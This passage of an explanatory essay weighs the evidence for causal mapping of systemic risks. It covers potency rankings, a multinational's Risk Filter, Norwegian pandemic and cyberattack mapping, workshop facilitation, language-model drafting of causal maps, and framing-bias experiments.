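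| Risk | Original map | With F to A | With F to A and B to F | With F to A and errors split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: supplier late | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| B: behind schedule | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| C: overtime | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| D: errors | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 each |
| E: rework | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| F: costs overrun | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

The reply is partly right. The delay ranks first or joint first in every version, because every vicious cycle on this map passes through it. Overtime ranks nearly as high. The order below them is unstable. Rework is above the late supplier on the original map, level with it on the second, below it on the third and above it again on the fourth. Splitting the errors changes only the wording, yet it doubles the potency of rework. A large map with several separate groups of loops may have no risk that they all pass through.

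The closest published evidence is discouraging, though it concerns centrality rather than potency. In *Using network analysis to identify leverage points based on causal loop diagrams*, Crielaard, Quax and colleagues (2023) took a diagram of how social norms affect body weight and drew four defensible alternative versions of the same system, adding intermediate steps in one and merging two loops in another. They then ranked the factors by betweenness (how often a factor lies on the shortest chain between two others) and closeness (how short the chains are from a factor to the rest), both with and without regard to the direction of the arrows.

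Only one of these four rankings, closeness measured along the arrows' direction, stayed mostly the same from version to version, and according to the paper that may well have been a coincidence. The other three changed, which could affect the choice of intervention. On the original diagram, the group's norm about weight had a higher betweenness than individual body mass index (BMI), which would favour community-wide campaigns. With the intermediate steps added, BMI had the higher betweenness, which would favour helping individuals change their diet.

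This result comes from one small system that the researchers altered deliberately, and it doesn't carry over directly to potency. Inserting a step in the middle of a link lengthens the chains on which betweenness and closeness depend, but it leaves every loop intact, so it can't change the potency of the existing risks. However, people who spell out a step often notice other things they need to add. When Crielaard and colleagues added energy expenditure to their diagram, they saw that they also needed links for the energy a body uses at rest, and new links can create new loops.

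A group can test its ranking with fairly little effort. It can remove the links that some members doubt, one at a time, and recompute the potencies after each change, then do the same while adding links that it considered but left out. If the same two or three risks stay at the top, it makes sense to start with them. If the order keeps changing, the group should consider those risks tied and choose between them on other grounds, such as how much harm each could do and how easy it is to treat.

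## What does mapping reveal that a list of risks misses?

The developers of causal mapping for risks claim that it has four main benefits over a list. A map shows how risks interact and combines what people in different departments know. People who build a map together also feel that it belongs to them, which makes them more willing to act on it. Finally, the map helps them target their remedies better. Three cases give some idea of how far these claims are true: a multinational project company, a Norwegian county during the Covid-19 pandemic, and an official scenario for a cyberattack.

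### Learning from projects that overran

Eden, Ackermann and Williams point out in *The Amoebic Growth of Project Costs* that people are often unsure what caused a large overrun. Suppose a project runs 30 million over budget and its managers can list ten design changes that cost 1 million each. The list leaves 20 million unexplained. A map might explain the rest if the changes arrived close together and set off a loop like the one in the construction example, where overtime led to errors and rework. The gap alone doesn't prove this, since a bid that was far too low would leave the same gap.

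Ackermann and colleagues built the Risk Filter for a multinational after studying its overruns. It existed in some form by September 2000, when Franco, Williams and colleagues presented it at a management conference in *Systemic risk filter* (2000). The company went on to use it at several stages of every new project and added the results to a project database. There were 450 respondents on just over 60 projects, or about seven per project. That is enough to cover several departments, although the total doesn't show who the respondents were.

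Respondents fill in the Risk Filter, so it works more like a questionnaire than a map. Its designers seem to have based the questions on the forensic work. Using causal analysis this way takes little effort, because a company can study a few projects in depth and then ask the resulting questions about all the others. But a fixed set of questions may miss a loop that none of the earlier projects had.

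Hindsight is also a problem, because analysts who know that a project overran will look for loops that explain it. Similar loops may have existed in projects that finished on time, and mapping some of those projects would help to settle this. The usage figures don't show whether the projects that looked most exposed on the Risk Filter later overran the most, but the company could have used its database to check.

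### A pandemic map with four million loops

The Norwegian pandemic project began in September 2020, seven months after the country's first Covid-19 case. Gonzalez and colleagues wanted participants from every sector that affected health care or was affected by the pandemic's impact on it, but they limited the group to 16 people so that it could work well online.

Five project members first suggested 51 roles and charted the topics each could speak about. A panel of 13 advisers, including those five, then commented on the list, which grew to 65 roles. The team scored each role by multiplying three numbers: how many topics the advisers thought it could cover, how many advisers made it a priority, and how many topics it covered on the chart. Multiplying is harsh, because a role that no adviser made a priority scores zero however many topics it covers. The team used the scores only as a guide,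 and also required at least one nominee for every topic.

The final list had 15 roles, including a municipal crisis coordinator, a care home manager, a senior police officer, an airport chief and an expert on medical supplies. The team added a "remarkable person", someone who had no contact with the other participants and was likely to argue well for a surprising view. Recruitment did not go entirely to plan; for example, no senior hospital manager attended, so an emergency medicine specialist took that place.

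The group held two two-hour workshops in December 2020 and four three-hour workshops in January and February 2021. In the first, participants entered risks without seeing one another's entries, then saw all of them and drew links between them. By the end they had about 180 risks. In the second, they checked parts of the map, added missing risks and argued over the links. In the remaining workshops, they adapted the map to a scenario for Agder, the county that includes Kristiansand, and developed strategies.

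The shortage of protective equipment shows how these risks made one another worse. Without enough equipment, care home and hospital staff catch the virus, which leaves fewer people to look after more patients. More infections also increase the demand for equipment, so the shortage gets worse. Meanwhile, people with possible cancer symptoms avoid the doctor for fear of infection, and hospitals postpone operations. Gonzalez and colleagues counted 17 vicious cycles in this small part of the system, 16 of which included the loss of health and care staff. A risk register could give staff shortages a high score without showing that buying protective equipment helps prevent them.

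The whole map had over four million loops, so the analysts used potency to direct the group's attention. The strategy work covered six topics: staff shortages in health care, mental health, social distancing, trust, vaccination and infection rates. For each topic, participants judged whether a proposed strategy was practical and how much effect it could have before April 2021. They also named the people who should carry it out.

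Eden and Gonzalez describe the results in the IBM Center for The Business of Government's *Addressing Complex and Cross-Boundary Challenges in Government*. The group agreed on 25 strategies. To prevent a shortage of health workers, for instance, it proposed vaccinating them first, stopping students from working at several sites, and keeping core hospital staff in fixed groups so that one infection would not send all of them into quarantine. Each strategy had a stated purpose, because Eden and Gonzalez think most strategies fail when people carry them out in a way that misses the point. (Their account has four workshops and ten hours of work, whereas the 2021 paper has six workshops, which add up to 16 hours. They acknowledge that they generalised the process for the later report.)

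In 2021 Gonzalez and colleagues called this work a "proof of concept" rather than a full analysis of systemic risks. The workshops were too few and too short for a full analysis. They also took place after normal working hours, and urgent Covid work sometimes kept people away. The project had no direct influence on Norway's Covid strategy, so participants had to take its recommendations to decision-makers.

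When the Omicron variant arrived, every Norwegian county had to produce a plan. In late December 2021, Kristiansand led new mapping workshops with the other municipalities in Agder and the regional hospital. Eden and Gonzalez report that the region implemented the resulting strategies, but they give no figures for the effect on infections, staffing or deaths.

The project had also planned to test its methods in Norway, Sweden and Italy between March and September 2022. According to a closing summary in Pandemic PACT's *SPRM*, a grant record, the project contributed to Agder's handling of Covid-19 and produced strategies against future pandemics, but the summary includes no results from the tests.

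### Did the official cyberattack scenario miss any loops?

Gonzalez and colleagues (2024) mapped a finished official analysis of a cyberattack, one of 25 scenarios by the Norwegian Directorate for Civil Protection. They chose it because they expected it to contain many connected risks. The 43 statements they numbered in the directorate's text formed no loops until Paulsen, the crisis manager, added six links, which created seven vicious cycles. Gonzalez and colleagues later mention only five added links, probably because they counted two that form a two-way arrow as one.

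The paper lists the loops, so it is possible to work out how many would remain if Paulsen had left out any one link:

| Added link | Reason for adding it | Vicious cycles without it |
|---|---|---|
| Public fear → emergency network barely works | Frightened people need more help and send messengers to busy rescuers | 2 |
| Emergency network barely works → no normal ambulance calls | People depend on the network to call for help | 3 |
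| Emergency network barely works → public information channels unavailable | Rescuers may notice dangers that the public should hear about | 5 |
| No normal ambulance calls → treatment delayed | Care becomes slower and less efficient | 5 |
| No normal ambulance calls → emergency network barely works | This adds to the rescue services' difficulties | 6 |
| More people seriously ill → treatment delayed | Hospitals become less efficient | 6 |

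Five of the seven loops depend on the link from public fear to the emergency network, and that link is doubtful as worded. The directorate's statement is about emergency phone numbers and the emergency services' communications network. Frightened people can overwhelm rescuers, but it is hard to see how they would damage a network that a cyberattack has already crippled. The two-way arrow between "emergency numbers barely work" and "people cannot call an ambulance in the usual way" is also doubtful, because the two statements describe nearly the same fact.

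A group could fix both problems by adding a new statement, "rescuers cannot keep up", drawing an arrow to it from public fear, and removing the arrow from ambulance calls back to the network. Fear would still feed back on the services, because if overstretched rescuers delay treatment, people come to harm and the public becomes more afraid. The links from delayed treatment to harm and from harm to fear were on the map before Paulsen changed it. The reworded map has three vicious cycles, all passing through delayed treatment. Paulsen's main point therefore still holds, but the top priority changes. Delayed treatment becomes the most potent risk, replacing the failing emergency network, which had a potency of 6 in the published analysis.

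One of the original seven loops does not involve the emergency network. Delayed treatment leads to cancelled appointments, some patients whose appointments are cancelled become seriously ill, and their care delays treatment for others. The loop is plausible but may be weak over five days. The directorate expected 200 to 300 people to become significantly more ill because of reduced treatment, which is 40 to 60 a day across the country, and some of them might not need extra care until the phones were working again.

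The authors also set up the exercise in a way that made finding a gap likely. Before running the search, they wrote that vicious cycles "must be expected" in a massive cyberattack. When the software found none, they concluded that the directorate's description must be incomplete. On that reasoning, no result could have counted in the directorate's favour. Paulsen was a co-author and an experienced champion of the software, and every loop he created was vicious. A crisis manager could presumably have added some balancing loops, since crisis plans consist largely of countermeasures.

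So the exercise shows a real gap, but the number seven is a poor measure of its size. The links drawn from the directorate's text include no route by which public fear could make the rescuers' job harder, and a planner would want to know about that. A fairer test would give the same map to several crisis managers who didn't know what the researchers hoped to find, and let them remove links as well as add them.

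Some of the effects the scenario left out did not involve loops, so an ordinary list could have included them. Gonzalez and colleagues point out that the attack would also stop hydroelectric power production, which would affect livestock, fish farms and refrigerators. The directorate estimated about 50 extra deaths and a net loss of more than 10 billion kroner, but the arrows on the map don't show which links contribute most to those totals.

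### Which benefits do the cases support?

**Interactions.** The best independent support for studying how risks interact comes from the commission that reviewed Norway's response to Covid-19. In April 2021 it found that the government had not considered how risk in one sector depends on risk in others, and it called for a system that would. This support is strong, but it does not necessarily extend to drawing causal maps. The commission also judged the government's handling of the pandemic good on the whole, so the omission does not seem to have ruined the response. All three cases turned up plausible interactions, but none included a test of whether the links were correct.

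**Views across departments.** The pandemic project supports this benefit best, because its organisers chose participants to cover different topics. The IBM Institute for Business Value's *Resilience in action* (Eden, Paulsen and Gonzalez) describes a later exercise in the same county that shows how much this choice matters. The three-hour pilot brought together experts from eight health care organisations, including hospital crisis managers, medical directors and local government representatives. The software found 18 vicious cycles. The two most potent risks were the lack of a coordinated message to the media and poor coordination between emergency response teams, each of which appeared in ten cycles.

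The third most potent risk was that the organisations understood the crisis differently. A hospital working alone would struggle to put that in its own register, because it would have only its own understanding. The participants managed organisations, so it is not surprising that they found problems of coordination, and a group of nurses and bus drivers would probably have drawn a different map. According to the pilot paper, the analysis was not conclusive because the group had not determined the strength of the links.

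The risk systemicity questionnaire for cities, which came out of the same research as the Risk Filter, provides weaker support. According to the University of Strathclyde's *Enhancing decision-making through new modelling methods of dependent risks*, planners in Glasgow, Kristiansand, San Sebastián and Rome used it in 2017, and it improved communication between municipal departments. Rome also acted on the resulting recommendations, for example by developing early warning systems for extreme weather.

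**Shared ownership.** The pandemic method deliberately tries to create ownership. A Mohn Foundation project poster (2022) lists six stages, from choosing people with an interest in the project and power over it to assigning responsibility for each strategy. Kristiansand adopted the software after the project, and the multinational kept using the Risk Filter, so both evidently found the work worthwhile.

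It is less clear that building a map together was the reason. Paulsen persuaded the municipality to adopt the software, and he and his co-authors list a committed leader among the conditions for success. Enthusiasm may also fade when such a person leaves, as in Shetland, where the second project manager found it hard to name an effect on daily risk work. The cyberattack case gives no evidence about ownership because no group built the map.

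Mapping may help people target mitigation better, but only the pandemic work got as far as choosing strategies, and its results are mixed. Giving health workers protective equipment was a sensible priority, but hospitals could have identified it without analysing four million loops. The municipality acknowledged that the authorities had already implemented some of the group's strategies, "thus confirming their efficacy", but this shows only that other people had the same idea. The map is more likely to have revealed the importance of mental health, because planners concerned with infections and hospital beds could easily have given it a lower priority.

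Eden and Gonzalez offer one outside check, research in *The Lancet* suggesting that countries with high trust and social cohesion managed the pandemic best. This matches two of the most significant parts of their map, which is mildly encouraging. But trust was already a common topic in early 2021, and the research compared countries, so it cannot show that Agder chose the right strategies.

The first workshop could have provided a much better test, because the participants had a complete list of their risks before they drew any links. The facilitator could have asked half of them to choose priorities from the list and the other half to build the map first. If both halves had chosen the same six topics, the map would have added little to the group's priorities, although it might still have improved the strategies. Controlled experiments on causal diagrams exist, but these cases did not include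 one.

### Who produced the evidence?

People who developed or promoted the method wrote nearly all of these accounts. The multinational hired Ackermann and colleagues to build the tool they later described. Gonzalez and Eden both listed the Norwegian company Stepchange AS as an affiliation on the 2021 paper. Stepchange managed the pandemic project, which was developing the mapping software further under a funding scheme for commercial applications. The funding was about $777,000, according to the grant record. The favourable feedback in the 2021 paper came from the municipality and the hospital, both project partners, and each had an employee among the authors.

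The 2024 paper states that none of its authors owned any of the software or worked for the company that did. That removes one financial conflict of interest, but Gonzalez had helped to develop the approach and Paulsen had campaigned for it. They and their co-author write that, as far as they know, strategy mapping (their name for this use of causal maps) is the only approach shown to have produced strategies against systemic risk that were both usable and used. Gonzalez is an author of all six publications they cite in support. The University of Strathclyde wrote its account to demonstrate the impact of its own research, and relied largely on statements from satisfied users.

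The reports may still be accurate. Inventors usually run the first trials of their own methods, and these authors disclose several unflattering details, including the poor attendance and the missing link strengths. But they also chose the cases, ran or supervised the analysis and decided what counted as success. None of the reports compares results with those of a similar group that used only a list. Even comparing Agder's infection figures with a neighbouring county's would prove little, because national rules affected both.

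Causal models sometimes face much tougher scrutiny in legal disputes. Howick and Eden were expert witnesses in a multi-billion-euro arbitration over a construction project, in which the other side relied on simulation models for 70% of its case. Howick and Eden argued that the models were flawed, and the tribunal agreed that it should not rely on them. A causal map has no equations for an opponent to check, as a simulation model does, so it would need a simpler kind of challenge. An organisation could ask a few people who did not help build the map to argue against the links that its main loops depend on.

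## Why is a mapping workshop hard to run, and what helps?

A mapping workshop is hard to run because it involves several tasks that often conflict, and most of the difficulty falls on the facilitator. The facilitator has to give people enough time both to think of risks and to link them, while keeping their statements at a similar level of detail. They also have to question doubtful links without telling the group what to believe, and stop a few confident people from taking over. Somebody has to decide what the map will leave out, and the result should make sense to colleagues who weren't there.

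### Time to gather and time to link

A group that spends too long collecting risks ends up with a long list and few arrows, much as the Shetland pilot did, while a group that starts linking too early gets a well-connected map of whatever came to mind first. The facilitator has to decide when to switch from collecting to linking, usually without knowing whether the people who have stopped typing are out of ideas or just tired.

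*Knowledge Acquisition Using Group Support Systems* (Pyrko, Eden and Howick, 2019) describes a project that was very short of time, with only three one-day workshops to gather material for the risk systemicity questionnaire for cities. Almost all of the 25 experts came from seven European cities, and about 15 attended each day. People from the same city shared a laptop running Group Explorer, the same software as in Shetland.

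| Workshop | Risks | Links | Links per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical infrastructure | 183 | 339 | 1.85 |
| Climate change | 339 | 515 | 1.52 |
| Social problems | 427 | 764 | 1.79 |

Pyrko and colleagues think the maps grew because participants gained practice, with more than half returning for another workshop, and because the topics became more complicated. Practice seems to have helped people add risks more than link them, because the number of links per risk did not rise. Leaving the social topic until last also worked well, since the group could return to the social consequences of the first two topics, but the researchers admit that this order was luck.

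They identify five demands on a process of this kind:

- Experts may be unwilling to share what they know, because it is the main source of their power at work.
- Their knowledge is complex and hard to interpret without its context.
- They have very little time.
- Each of them knows only part of the subject, so somebody has to merge the parts.
- What they know is partly subjective, so they need a chance to argue about it.

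Anonymous typing made people more willing to share, and it saved time because everyone could type at once. The arrows recorded the context of each risk and linked contributions from different people. The facilitator stopped now and then so that the group could discuss the map and voice disagreements. Pyrko and colleagues conclude that the software met all five demands. They argue that interviews or questionnaires would have done worse, but they did not run either for comparison.

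The demands also conflict. The team prioritised collecting a lot of knowledge quickly and spent little workshop time organising it. Participants felt only limited ownership of the maps, and Pyrko and colleagues thought they were unlikely to remember the contents or find their way around them. This did little harm in their project because the cities were going to use the questionnaire, not the maps. It would be a serious problem for a company that wanted its managers to act on the map.

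Organisers can save workshop time by collecting risks beforehand. *Appraising cascading systemic risks, ‘watchpoints’, and interventions* (Oliver, Doherty and colleagues, 2025) describes how this was done in SysRisk, a British project on threats to health from air pollution, animal-borne disease and food insecurity. The project recruited 36 experts, 12 for each subject, to work with 14 members of its team. Before the first meeting, the team asked each expert for three short accounts or flow charts of how a risk might damage health in the UK. It then merged these into draft maps of "risk cascades", or chains of events that end in harm.

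The project held seven workshops, two for each subject and one for all three together. In the first round, the experts corrected the drafts and added interventions (actions to reduce a risk) and watchpoints (data that would show whether a risk was becoming real). They scored each cascade for likelihood and impact, and four high-scoring cascades from each subject went forward to the second round. There they discussed how far the interventions would reduce the risk, what obstacles they faced and what side effects they might have. In the joint workshop, participants considered how to carry out the interventions, and whether those for one subject would help or harm the others.

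The project produced 39 cascades with 681 watchpoints and interventions, or about 17 per cascade. Even with the drafts prepared in advance, Oliver and colleagues ran short of time. The project lasted 12 months, and they would have liked longer to develop the cascades and find the connections between them. They also had to cover watchpoints and interventions in the same session, and they suggest that a separate workshop might have been better.

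### Comparable statements

A map can easily mix broad statements, such as "climate change", with specific ones, such as "the pump at the north depot fails". The broad statement will probably get more arrows, because many more things can cause it or follow from it, and so it may look like the most important node. The facilitator has to notice the mismatch and ask for something more specific, such as which effect of climate change worries the group.

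SysRisk had a similar problem with its interventions. The experts judged that 34 of the 49 interventions for animal-borne disease would also help food security, and that 9 would help air quality. Of the 44 for air quality, 22 would help food security, although 12 of those depended heavily on context. But Oliver and colleagues noticed that interventions that seemed to help several subjects tended to be vaguer about who would carry them out and with what resources. One was to encourage people to eat fewer animal products. Participants in the joint workshop turned it into more specific proposals, such as subsidising healthy vegetarian food, and could then name likely losers, such as livestock farmers. An intervention may therefore seem to help several subjects partly because it is vaguely worded.

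### Questioning links without taking over

Facilitators who question only the links that seem odd to them will gradually move the map towards their own view, even if they never propose a link themselves. *Facilitator Influence in Group Support Systems* describes facilitator influence as a paradox, because a facilitator needs it to help a group, but it also changes what the group produces. Facilitators may also bias the outcome without meaning to, or have aims of their own.

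One safeguard is to ask about every link in a loop the group plans to act on, including the links that seem obvious. If people still disagree about a link, the facilitator can mark it as disputed instead of ruling on it.

This influence continues after the workshop. In the cities project, the researchers merged similar risks, reworded unclear ones, reversed some arrows and connected isolated statements. They also added links they considered obvious or well supported, although they were not experts in every subject on the maps. They checked one another's work, consulted research and government reports, and asked the cities to validate parts of the material. The tidying and analysis took a significant part of the project's working time.

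These precautions are sensible, but a few additions can change a map a lot. In the Norwegian cyberattack case, six added links created seven vicious cycles. Analysts should record who added each link so that readers can see which loops came from the group.

### Dominant members and missing expertise

*Running systems mapping workshops* (Barbrook-Johnson and Penn, 2022) lists power dynamics, disagreement and disengagement among the common problems. Anonymous typing reduces the advantage of senior people, but only until the group starts to discuss the links and everyone can see who is talking. Group Explorer can alert the facilitator when contributions are uneven, though the number of statements people enter is a poor guide to their influence. A director might enter three statements and then spend ten minutes defending one. The facilitator can ask a quieter participant for an example, or have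 pairs write down their view of a link before the whole group discusses it.

Groups can also be too polite. In team building, people tend to avoid uncomfortable discussions, so sensitive issues don't come up (de Gooyert, 2023). A workshop that aims for shared ownership may have the same problem, and the map will then omit any risk that nobody dares to mention.

Sometimes a whole field dominates the group. The SysRisk team wanted a mix of political, economic, social, technological, legal and environmental expertise, and estimated each candidate's expertise from research profiles and staff web pages. The air quality group was still strong on the environment and politics and weaker on the rest. When the team compared its estimates with nine participants' own scores, it appeared to have overestimated their political expertise. Oliver and colleagues suggest using web pages for a first selection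 and then asking people to score themselves. Both steps have to happen before the group is final, because a facilitator can do little about missing expertise during the workshop.

The intended mix was different in the cities project, where each city typically tried to send a specialist in each of the three topics and one generalist. According to Pyrko and colleagues, the generalists kept the discussion on how risks interact when specialists might otherwise have gone into the details of their own fields.

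### Where does the map stop?

A group can trace causes back almost indefinitely, so it needs a boundary. SysRisk covered harm to people's health in the UK from risks that could materialise within a few years, even if the causes lay abroad. Even with a clear boundary, people can define the same term differently. Some people take food security to mean that the UK grows its own food, whereas in the project it meant that everyone can get healthy, sustainable food. A threat to imports looks quite different under the two definitions.

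Inside the boundary, the experts were keen to discuss matters in the news, such as labour shortages and protests over home insulation, but neglected others, such as cybersecurity risks from AI. Oliver and colleagues also acknowledge that their method largely left out compounding risks. Most of the cascades were linear, with some aggravating factors such as climate change, because the team could not include every slow process that makes a system more vulnerable. This is a significant limitation for a project on systemic risk, because a linear cascade has no feedback loops, and two cascades on separate maps may each look manageable even if they would be disastrous together.

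A short time horizon makes slow processes especially easy to miss. For example, pollination might continue for years while the number of pollinating species falls, and then fail quickly. A count of species would give an earlier warning than a measure of how much pollen reaches the crops, but a group that looks only a few years ahead has little reason to include the number of species in its map.

Different groups may also draw different boundaries around the same problem. In *The importance of eliciting stakeholders' system boundary perceptions for problem structuring*, Pluchinotta, Salvia and Zimmermann (2022) compared maps by two groups in Thamesmead, a district of south-east London. One group worked on the environment and government, and the other came from a housing association. Both mapped how to improve the area's buildings, water and green spaces and maintain them in the long term.

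The environment and government group included flood risk and resilience, and had 14 variables on water management, while the housing association had only one on water. The housing association had a large section on governance and investment, which the other group covered with one variable, "funding". Rather surprisingly, only the environment and government group included housing affordability.

The most connected variable also differed, with recreational use of the natural environment first for the environment and government group and the investment programme first for the housing association. Biodiversity came second on both maps. Each map might have looked complete to the people who drew it. The comparison is imperfect because the first group met in person and the second met online, but the online format is unlikely to explain the missing floods.

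A facilitator can use the same idea on a smaller scale by asking people from each department to list what they would leave just outside the map and comparing the lists. Reserving ten minutes for slow changes and risks that haven't been in the news also helps.

### Making sense to people who weren't there

Participants can often read a crowded map because they remember the discussion, but it is harder for colleagues who missed it. The SysRisk team dealt with this by splitting its material into separate cascades, writing a short prose account of each, and making overview maps to show how related cascades connect. The maps are interactive, so readers can open notes on an item or arrow. This approach takes a lot of writing, and readers can easily miss a loop that runs through several cascades unless it appears on an overview map.

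An easy way to test the finished map is to ask a colleague who missed the workshop to explain one of its loops. If they can't, the statements probably make sense only to the people who wrote them.

### What does the software leave to skill?

Software speeds up mapping and lets people contribute anonymously and remotely. In the cities project, about 15 people used it to produce hundreds of linked risks in a day. PRSM, which the SysRisk team used, shows each change to everyone at once, so people can build a map together from their own desks. But someone still has to decide which of two similar statements to keep, or notice that an engineer has gone quiet because she disagrees.

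Some experimental evidence suggests that a facilitator helps a group more than software does. *An Experiment Assessing Group Support System and Facilitator Effects on Meeting Outcomes* compared 48 groups that had a facilitator, meeting software, both or neither. Each group designed a production strategy and then carried it out. The groups with a facilitator worked together better and felt more cohesive. Software alone did not bring these benefits, but facilitation and software tended to strengthen each other's effects. Neither made a significant difference to how well the groups performed, and the results depended on how good the facilitator was. The groups were not drawing causal maps and the software dates from the 1990s, so this is only a rough guide to mapping workshops.

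The skills a facilitator needs are mostly social. *Issues and Concerns About Computer-Supported Meetings* (1996) reports interviews with 37 practising facilitators, who saw communication and group-process skills as critical to their success. Beginners may still manage the simpler stages of a workshop. *Automated facilitation of electronic meetings* (Wong and Aiken, 2003) compared an automated facilitator with human experts and novices. On simple tasks where groups generated and ranked ideas, the automated facilitator did as well as the experts and better than the novices. This suggests that much of what an expert adds at those stages is routine, and that a novice with a good script could probably learn it. Linking is likely to be harder, because the facilitator has to follow an argument and question it.

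Miller notes in *Facilitator Effects On The Process Of GSS Appropriation* that research has not consistently shown benefits from either meeting software or trained facilitators. Asking participants whether these helped is not a reliable test, because they may have what de Gooyert calls an illusion of productivity. People in a brainstorming group are convinced that they get more done than they would by working alone and pooling their results.

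### Can a language model draft the map?

A language model can list the causal claims in reports or interview transcripts, which could save much of the time people spend on gathering and linking. An early test, *From text to map*, gave a program the source texts of 20 published diagrams and written answers from 30 people, which three modellers had also turned into diagrams. The program found about 60% of the links and feedback loops in both sets of diagrams. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Automated Causal Loop Diagram Generation* (Liu, 2025) reports better results with carefully designed prompts. For simple structures, the drafts were similar in quality to experts' diagrams.

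In *AI-assisted causal mapping* (2025), Powell and Cabral of the software company Causal Map gave OpenAI's GPT-4 about 15 pages of interviews from an evaluation of an agriculture and nutrition programme. Experts had already coded the same interviews by hand. Powell and Cabral checked each link the model found. To count as correct, a link had to join the right two factors in the right direction, and the speaker had to be making a causal claim that was not hypothetical. Without a list of labels to choose from, the model found 180 links, of which 84% were fully correct. With some of the experts' labels, it found 172, of which 87% were fully correct.

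These are good results for single links, but a loop is correct only if all its links are. At 87% accuracy per link, a loop of four links has a 57% chance of being correct if errors are independent. Inconsistent labels were another major source of variation, and processing the text in batches could make them worse. If the model writes "staff shortages" in one batch and "lack of nurses" in another, a loop that should pass through both may never close. The model's detailed maps differed from the experts' maps, but the two looked broadly similar once Powell and Cabral kept only the main topics and the most frequent links.

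These figures are also hard to apply to risk maps. Powell and Cabral told the model to ignore hypothetical statements, but a risk map consists mostly of things that haven't happened yet. They did not record the sign of each link separately, and without signs nobody can tell a vicious cycle from a balancing loop. The sample was small, the rating was informal, and their firm sells the software. They advise against using the method for high-stakes judgements about particular links without checking those links.

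Drafts also vary with the model and the prompt. In *The Agentic Leash* (2026), two models drew fuzzy causal maps from the same newspaper article. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro produced 12 nodes without guidance and 15 with it, while OpenAI's GPT-4.1 produced 24 without and 20 with. Better instructions can help a lot. In *LLM-Powered, Expert-Refined Causal Loop Diagramming via Pipeline Algebra* (2025), a one-hour rewrite of the instructions, which added rules of good practice and removed the problem statement, led to a diagram that followed the usual conventions and captured the system better.

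OpenAI and Google have since released much stronger models, so these tests probably understate what a group could get today. Organisations that may not want to send a list of their weaknesses to an outside company could run a model on their own computers instead. *Benchmarking System Dynamics AI Assistants* (2026) ranks both kinds of model on how well they draw causal loop diagrams from text and discuss them. It also documents problems with running large models locally, including badly formatted output, limits on text length and crashes.

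### Would the group still learn from a draft?

Even if a draft closely matches an expert's map, a group may not learn anything from it. A workshop should also help people understand one another's work, and they probably gain much of that understanding by arguing over the links. In the cities project, participants typed in the risks themselves but still felt little ownership of the maps, partly because they had done so little of the organising. People given a finished map would presumably feel even less ownership.

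SysRisk is a more encouraging example. Its experts also started from drafts but still added many interventions and watchpoints, so a draft need not stop people from contributing. However, the team had based those drafts on the experts' own accounts, and the number of additions doesn't measure how much they learned.

*Automating Group Model Building Sessions with LLM-Based Agents Acting as Domain Experts* describes a simulated workshop. Software agents play the experts, looking up evidence and proposing links, and moderator agents merge the results. The developers intend this for preliminary diagrams and acknowledge that it does not replace engagement with stakeholders. In White and Barbrook-Johnson's 2025 guidance, a model extracts pairs of causes and effects from texts, and people then refine the preliminary map.

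Drafting from documents has a more basic limit, which is that documents can omit links. A model that perfectly extracted the links in the official cyberattack scenario would have found no loops, because the crisis manager supplied the links that closed them. A model could suggest such links from its general knowledge, but nobody in the organisation would have proposed them, and the group would still have to decide whether it believed them.

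It therefore seems safer to bring in the model after the group has drawn its own map. *Evaluation and Review of Causal Loop Diagrams using Large Language Models* describes something similar for the risk of power-grid outages. A model draws the diagram many times, and analysts compare the results with a map by human experts. They score each link by how often it appears in the drafts and look for topics that the experts left out. A high score shows only that the model draws the link consistently, and it could be making the same mistake each time. Still, the facilitator could read out five links that the model often drew and the group did not, and ask whether anybody wants to add them.

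## Does drawing a map improve judgement, and would another group draw the same one?

Drawing a causal map before making a choice seems to make people less sensitive to the wording of the options, although thinking harder may do the same. In an experiment that scored groups on their decisions, those that drew diagrams did no better than those that held ordinary meetings. There is more evidence that mapping workshops help people agree than that they improve decisions. It is largely unknown whether a second group would draw the same map, but the number of links people draw depends heavily on how the organiser asks for them.

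### Mapping before or after the choice

A framing effect occurs when people choose differently between the same options because the wording has changed. In the standard example, a disease threatens 600 people. One programme will save 200 of them, and the other has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Most people choose the first. A second version describes the same programmes by how many people will die. Under the first programme, 400 people will die. Under the second, there is a one-third chance that nobody will die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 will. Most people who see this version choose the second programme.

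In *Breaking the frame* (1999), Hodgkinson, Bown and colleagues tested whether drawing a causal map protects people against this effect. They gave final-year management students a detailed scenario about a strategic decision, worded positively for some and negatively for others. In each group, some students drew a causal map before choosing and the rest drew it afterwards. The wording swayed the students who chose first, but not those who mapped first. A second experiment replicated this with senior managers, using a scenario close to a dilemma their organisation faced at the time.

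Everyone in these experiments drew a map, so the experiments compare choices made after studying the problem at length with choices made before. They can't show whether drawing the arrows helped or only the extra thought did. Removing a framing effect also doesn't make a choice correct, since people who ignore the wording can still all choose the worse option.

### Would thinking harder do as well?

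In *Eliminating a framing bias by using simple instructions to 'think harder'*, Wright and Goodwin (2002) reported that a "think-harder" treatment, simpler than causal mapping, removed the framing bias in undergraduates, and that experienced respondents did not show the bias in the first place. If they are right, mapping is an elaborate way to correct a bias that experienced managers may not have. They also argued that the original tasks did not capture how experienced people avoid risks and invent new strategies.

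Hodgkinson, Maule and colleagues (2002) replied in *Further reflections on the elimination of framing bias in strategic decision making* that the proposed alternative was really a decision tree, a diagram that branches at each choice and chance event. They thought this was by no means simpler than a causal map. They used Wright and Goodwin's own data to defend the realism of their original studies, and argued that the alternative failed to remove the bias and confused people.

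So the two sides disagree about both what the rival treatment was and whether it worked. A cleaner test would randomly assign people to draw a map, to write out their reasons for the same length of time, or to choose straight away. If the wording swayed the writers no more than the mappers, drawing a map would give no more protection against framing than writing out reasons. Either way, it makes sense for a group to draw its map before anyone argues for a particular option, since this takes no extra time.

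It is less clear how far these results apply to risk maps. A map that contains only things that could go wrong is itself a negative frame, and the framing experiments do not show whether drawing one makes people more willing to gamble. The example question from Shetland asked about opportunities as well as risks, which may have offset the negative framing a little.

### Do groups that draw diagrams make better decisions?

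Group model building is the technique most similar to causal mapping that has a body of controlled research. A facilitator helps a group build a model of how a system behaves over time. In the simplest form, the group draws only a causal loop diagram.

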